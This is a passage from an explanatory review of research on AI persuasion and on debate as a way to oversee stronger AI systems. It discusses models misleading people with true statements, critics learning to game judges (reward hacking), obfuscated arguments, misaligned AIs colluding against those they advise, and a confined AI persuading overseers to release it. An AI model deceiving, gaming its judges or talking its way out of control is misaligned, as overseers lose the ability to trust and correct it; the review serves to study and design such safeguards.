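The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, isn't in the table because it followed the instruction to argue for a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

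Arguments against the theories did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard such arguments moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The scale may explain part of this. Participants started at about 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

Participants' impressions of the AI did not reliably indicate whether it was honest. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories higher than the one that debunked them on argument quality and new information. This pattern reversed in a pooled analysis of all four experiments that included only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions. People who trusted AI more at the start shifted their beliefs more in whichever direction it argued.

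Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing possibly false claims because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. If so, a false belief could spread more slowly than a true one even when an AI can instil both equally well.

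The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims. Belief ended up about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from an AI that had read the whole earlier conversation, and few people misled in ordinary life get a correction like that.

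### False statements and false conclusions

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, but left its success in debunking them about the same. In 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it. A review of some of these found that it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. These figures imply that failing to argue for the theory and arguing for it less effectively contributed about equally to the drop, though Costello and colleagues put more weight on the first.

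The instruction cut the share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. Belief in the theories still rose, because true statements can be used to support a false conclusion. Even without the instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of its conversations, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points.

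For example, an AI could support the theory about chemicals from aircraft by describing MKUltra, the CIA's real research into mind control. Everything it said about MKUltra could be true and still leave the listener much too confident that a similar programme exists today. Psychologists call using true statements to mislead "paltering". It is a way of filtering evidence, and checking each statement separately won't reveal it.

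Lying more also didn't make the newer models more persuasive. When they argued for conspiracy theories, 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Yet Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

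Experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and the American election before them, also compared accuracy with persuasion. These were the experiments in which about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how chatbots told to stick to facts argued for one candidate or the other. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 2,306 American participants. The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, whose opinions shifted by about ten points. The shift in the United States was around two or three points.

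In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". The difference in accuracy doesn't show which candidate deserved to win, since a preference for a candidate isn't true or false in the way a quiz answer is. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* sums up that year's election research as showing that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

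The election experiments can't establish whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because nobody randomly assigned chatbots to be accurate or inaccurate, and arguments for different candidates differ in many other ways. The results do show that chatbots could persuade people while making inaccurate claims. Making factual claims still seems to matter. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that a model became substantially less persuasive when researchers told it to avoid them.

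### Why the advantage varies

True claims have their greatest advantage where listeners can check the argument. With the trick logic questions that Mercier describes, a listener can test each step of an explanation, and an argument for a wrong answer will fail at one of the steps. Participants in the quiz and conspiracy experiments were much less able to check what they were told. The quiz's rules forbade web searches, and the median conversation about a conspiracy theory lasted between five and ten minutes. Someone who hears a statistic about aircraft exhaust in a conversation that short can judge only whether it sounds right. These experiments are therefore better evidence about people who don't check what they hear than about people who do.

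It also matters whether the good evidence is all on one side. In a trivia question about a date, an AI can assert a wrong year as easily as the right one. Arguing for a conspiracy theory takes a longer case, and an AI that has to be accurate may run out of material. The sceptical side can have the advantage even when little evidence about an event is settled. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Conversations with an AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attack. Pointing out that a theory has no evidence yet may be enough to weaken it.

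Finally, the results depend on how developers build and instruct the AI. True claims had a huge advantage with GPT-5.2, but only because it usually refused to argue for the conspiracy theory. The people it talked to may have been no better than anyone else at spotting a bad argument. Claude Opus 4.6 also had its normal safeguards, but it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of its conversations. A company can therefore make its own AI favour the truth, but that doesn't protect people from someone else's. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, as it did with the version of GPT-4o used in the first experiment.

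### A far more capable arguer

A better arguer might weaken an advantage that many people hope truth has, which is that lies eventually run out of support. GPT-4o had a limited number of true facts that seemed to support a conspiracy theory, and it often failed to make a case from them. An AI that knew much more could find better facts and anticipate the objections that would expose the gaps in its argument. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, suggests that wide knowledge already helps models construct more compelling false arguments than people can. Jones and Bergen add that developers could train models to exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance, which might produce arguments that persuade for reasons no human understands.

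Claude's lead over the human persuaders in the quiz is consistent with this. Claude's partners scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the humans' partners when the persuaders argued for right answers, and 7.3 points lower when they argued for wrong ones. But this is weak evidence, because the quiz takers who heard truthful arguments were already getting most questions right, which left Claude less room to outdo the humans.

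The conspiracy experiments allow a rough comparison between older and newer models. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. Claude, Gemini and Grok raised it by 20.1 points on average and lowered it by 20.3. The newer models were over 50% more persuasive in both directions, and true claims gained no advantage over false ones. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the participants were younger in the later experiment and the newer models wrote about twice as much. Still, it doesn't support the hope that better AI will automatically favour the truth.

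Greater ability could also give true claims a larger advantage over false ones. An AI arguing for a true conclusion can invite tests that a liar would have to avoid, such as an experiment the listener runs. A more capable AI would be better at finding tests simple enough for an ordinary person to run. If listeners came to expect such tests, an AI that couldn't offer one would look suspicious.

Such tests would help little with claims about what the AI will do after its release, and a superintelligence trying to mislead its makers could keep to subjects where nobody could test its claims. The instruction to use only accurate arguments also offers little reassurance. It worked because GPT-4o tried to obey it, and an AI that obeyed it fully could still mislead people with true statements.

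The quiz is more encouraging, because the listeners themselves grew to distrust Claude. But their distrust depended on catching it in a falsehood, and a far more capable AI would presumably make fewer mistakes they could catch.

### Tracking the advantage as AI improves

Researchers could measure whether the advantage of truth grows or shrinks by giving successive models the same task. Participants would choose between two answers to questions that specialists can answer correctly but on which laypeople do no better than chance. Researchers would randomly assign the AI to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. If a model refuses to argue for falsehoods, they would need a version trained to comply, because otherwise the results would measure the model's safeguards instead of the strength of its arguments.

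Suppose an older model gets people to choose its answer 75% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, a 15-point advantage for true answers. That advantage would grow to 28 points if a newer model scored 90% and 62%, but shrink to 2 points if it scored 90% and 88%.

The experiment should also vary whether the AI can lie and whether listeners can check its claims. Some versions of each model could lie freely, while others could send only statements that independent checkers had approved. If the advantage of true claims over false ones shrank with newer models even under that restriction, those models would be getting better at misleading people with true statements. Half the participants would answer immediately, and the other half would first get 20 minutes with reliable reference works. If the advantage disappeared among those who answered immediately but survived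 among those who checked, people could still protect themselves from more persuasive models by checking. If it disappeared in both groups, they would need help beyond reference works.

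## Whether opposing AIs and other safeguards protect listeners

Reference works can't settle most of what a far more capable AI might argue about, but a second AI of similar ability might help. If two equally persuasive AIs took opposite sides, their efforts might cancel out, though this wouldn't correct any mistakes the listener already believed. Ideally, the AIs would expose each other's errors and leave the listener closer to the truth. But people tried to persuade the owner of the Manifold market from both sides and he still gave in, so opposition alone doesn't guarantee that the arguments will cancel out or that the listener will get closer to the truth.

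### Settling a large question by checking one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AIs whose answers people can't check directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. Neither is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer.

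A small version of one of their examples shows how this could work. Suppose an AI called Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16, and she claims 7 when the true count is 6. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and she splits that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's next claim |
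|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime and 10 isn't |

Bob now says that 9 isn't prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. Her two counts have to add up to her previous claim each time, so if that claim is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and Bob can pick it. If she had started with the true count, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and Bob would have lost.

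The judge only has to do a few additions and check one number. Sixteen numbers take four splits, and a trillion would take only about 40. But the judge never checks the rest of the range, and trusts it because Bob wanted to win and would have challenged a worse error if he had found one. The method therefore depends on Bob being able to find Alice's errors.

In theory, a debate between two AIs greatly extends what a limited judge can settle. A judge who hears only one side can confirm only answers that come with a proof short enough to check. With two ideal debaters, the same judge could settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is which player would win a Go game of limited length if both played perfectly.

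The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every part of a false case and an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this claim as a hypothesis to test. In their first experiment, a judge program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. For this result, the lying program had to name its false digit in advance. It did much better when it was allowed to change its claim during the game.

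Irving and colleagues also worried about human judges. Someone who already believes Alice's false answer may reject the true premises Bob needs to refute it. Under the rules, Alice should lose if Bob shows that one of her points was misleading, but a judge may keep believing another of her points because it is emotionally powerful. Many real judgments also require weighing several kinds of evidence together, which is difficult in a debate that follows one line of argument.

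### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the method in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found ways to counter most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the AI when it makes the statement. Its opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy won't know which answer would now help. Debaters could also mislead using only true statements, so the researchers let debaters dispute whether a set of statements supported the answer, as well as whether each one was true.

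Researchers studying debate between AIs had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaw, even though both know there must be one.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its publishers chose because it is extremely hard to factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, and an honest debater uses one to show that RSA-2048 has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof that the test works contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example,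 but they could construct subtler ones for every physics question they studied.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A sound argument passes this check every time and the flawed one passes 98% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that an argument is sound. An AI could produce flawed arguments like this without knowingly stating anything false, by repeatedly adding claims that sound reasonable but that it can't check.

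Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for us to search for flaws or would still hold with a few flaws in it. They think many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. Experts often have good reason to be confident because of long experience, even when they can't give a layperson an argument in which every step can be checked. An AI could have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an argument is short in a form that an AI can check, it may be far too long for the AI to write out in a form that humans can check.

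### What later theory repairs

The 2018 theory also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the honest AI has to write out its whole argument in a form humans could check, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

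*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a debate format that avoids this by giving the two AIs different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then must pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

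In the RSA-2048 example, Bob knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, so he might give each a probability of 50%. To win, Alice has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the factors are either. Bob now wins when neither side can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments while using about as much computing as Alice.

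But Alice will also lose with some correct arguments. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose it has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true. The conclusion has a 90% chance of being true if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. No human could reliably tell those two cases apart, so Alice loses with this argument.

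This is the right way to err if the conclusion is that a confined AI is safe to release. But it also means debate can't establish a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are long and fragile. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### What judges decide after hearing both sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two AIs with access to the text argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. People chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78%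 with a single adviser and 88% after a debate.

The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive by having them draft up to 16 replies and send the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges made more correct decisions when the debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. But when a single adviser argued unopposed, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

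The checked quotations probably gave the judges much of their protection. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, an AI defending the wrong answer could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way to discover it. The debaters' main advantage over the judges was having read the text, whereas a superintelligence would also reason better.

Two later experiments tested debate on subjects about which people already had beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus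 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

For the story questions, the first figure in each pair comes from judges who had no help. In all three experiments, people did better after hearing both sides than after hearing one, but the gains were much smaller without checked quotations. In the newest experiment, people who heard a debate were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

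After hearing both sides, people were more often right when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues counted only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75%, though this left little more than a quarter of the judgments. Someone who can postpone a decision when they feel unsure could therefore avoid many mistakes.

Neither of the later experiments varied how persuasive the debaters were. The finding that better debaters help the judge therefore comes from AI judges and 2024 models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, since it found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held. This helps a listener only if those positions are correct. The effect may also result from companies training their models to be honest, and an AI that wanted to deceive people might argue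 just as persuasively for positions it didn't hold.

### AIs as judges, and AIs that learn to win

Humans are too slow to judge every debate used in training, so weaker AIs would have to judge most of them. Results with AI judges are less consistent. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

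In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a possible explanation for when an AI critic helps. They had one AI solve programming problems or logic puzzles and another criticise the solution before a weaker AI judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The explanation is plausible, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A single criticism was as useful as a longer exchange, so a listener may get most of the benefit by asking one independent AI what is wrong with an argument.

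Repeated training gives an AI many chances to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI accepted its answer. The judge accepted more and more answers, but the share that were correct began to fall. Training a critic alongside the solver largely prevented this. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

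At first, though, the critic learned to fool the judge too. The judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by penalising criticisms above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think that training AIs to debate will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them similarly. The restriction worked because the researchers knew that the judge favoured length. A far more capable AI might exploit weaknesses in human judges that nobody had anticipated.

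### Whether the other AI would object

In all these experiments, the researchers provided an opponent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that outside a laboratory, the second AI might choose not to expose the first one's lie, or might never see it. Two AIs with different goals could still benefit from cooperating against the people they advise. If the official's AI lies about the adviser in a private conversation, a rival company's AI won't see the lie and so can't object to it.

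Even an official who did see two trusted AIs contradict each other might be no harder to mislead, because they might stop trusting both, pick a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The post recommends giving rival AIs access to each other's work and a way to alert people to lies. It also recommends preventing copies of the same AI from sharing memory across a government, which would make it harder for them to tell everyone the same false story. It also suggests offering AIs rewards for reporting their own lies. The writer doesn't think any of these clearly solves the problem.

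### Asking other people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. When they combined people's separate answers by majority vote, debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, debate raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

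Discussion among AI judges can do harm because outnumbered judges often give in, even when they are right. When a panel had to reach agreement, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

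It helps to ask several people with different sources of information, and to get their answers before they talk to each other. But a majority vote magnifies whatever tendency the voters have. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If a persuasive AI has talked to all three and reduced their chances to 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

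### Waiting, labels and shorter messages

Waiting before acting gives persuasion time to wear off. Much of GPT-4o's persuasive effect faded within a month. SoundLogic later regretted letting Tuxedage's AI out of the box, so a required one-day wait might have changed the result. But no one in the persuasion experiments had to wait before making a decision, and people also forget good arguments. Waiting would help little if the AI could keep talking to the person in the meantime.

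Labels on AI-written text would probably protect listeners less. In the conspiracy and quiz experiments, people changed their minds even when they knew that they were, or might be, talking to an AI. An official who relies on an AI assistant already knows that it is an AI, so a label would add nothing. Anyone using AI to deceive people would leave the label off. Software that detects AI-written text could then help, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that it would keep working against AIs that could practise evading it.

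Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages has better evidence behind it, because it removed the AI's entire lead over coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, without the limit, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Knowing more about the issue protected people only slightly. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. A length limit would also make honest AIs less useful, and even with the limit, the AI persuaded people as well as the best human group did.

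### Models that refuse

Developers can also train models not to argue for harmful things. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tested this by asking models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, ranging from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should kidnap people for ransom. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, so the researchers could include extreme topics without exposing real people to the arguments.

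Many models tried to persuade users on clearly harmful topics. GPT-4o refused on only 10% to 40% of these topics, depending on the kind of harm, and almost never did after a little extra training to remove its safeguards. Claude 4 Opus was more cautious but still tried in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a user should join the terrorist group ISIS.

Some of these results broke Google's own policies for Gemini. After the researchers reported them, Google released a version that was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme things. So a company can improve its models quickly once someone measures the problem. But the tested models are now more than a year old, and newer ones still vary widely, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the conspiracy experiments.

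Refusals protect people mainly from others who want to misuse an AI. They wouldn't stop an AI that had its own reasons for misleading someone, and what it asked that person to do might look harmless. For example, it might advise a politician to dismiss a colleague. AIs aren't forbidden to give such advice, and an honest assistant might sometimes have to.

### What would survive a larger gap in ability

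Debate seems to become less reliable as the AIs get further ahead of the judge. In work by Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, a weaker AI oversaw a stronger one in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the stronger AI improved. The mathematics experiment is slightly more encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but an additional round of debate made up for this. They tested only modest gaps in ability, and nobody knows how many rounds a human would need to judge a superintelligence, or whether any number would be enough.

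Safeguards depend least on the gap in ability between the AI and the listener when something other than the listener's impression decides the outcome, such as a program that checks quotations or proofs and that the AI can't tamper with. A debate has a similar advantage if it ends in a question the listener can easily check, such as whether 9 is prime. Labels, background knowledge and discussion all leave the final judgment to the person the AI is trying to persuade, so they should get weaker as the AI gets better at persuading.

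People can also agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to accept an AI's argument, and refuse to change that rule during a conversation. This is like Scott Alexander's policy of not letting clever arguments move him, except that it relies on a test instead of experts. The AI-box games show that a person who has resolved to refuse may still give in, so it would be safer if no one person could break the rule.

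Requiring several people to agree helps only while each of them can resist persuasion. Suppose five people talk to a confined AI separately, and all five must approve its release. If it has an independent 50% chance of persuading each of them, it will get all five approvals about 3% of the time. If its chance with each is 95%, it will succeed about 77% of the time. The arrangement would be much stronger if some of the five never talked to the AI or read anything it wrote, and based their decisions only on independent test results. The AI could then influence them only through the people it had already persuaded.

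That arrangement would help much less with moral questions, because no agreed test can settle them.
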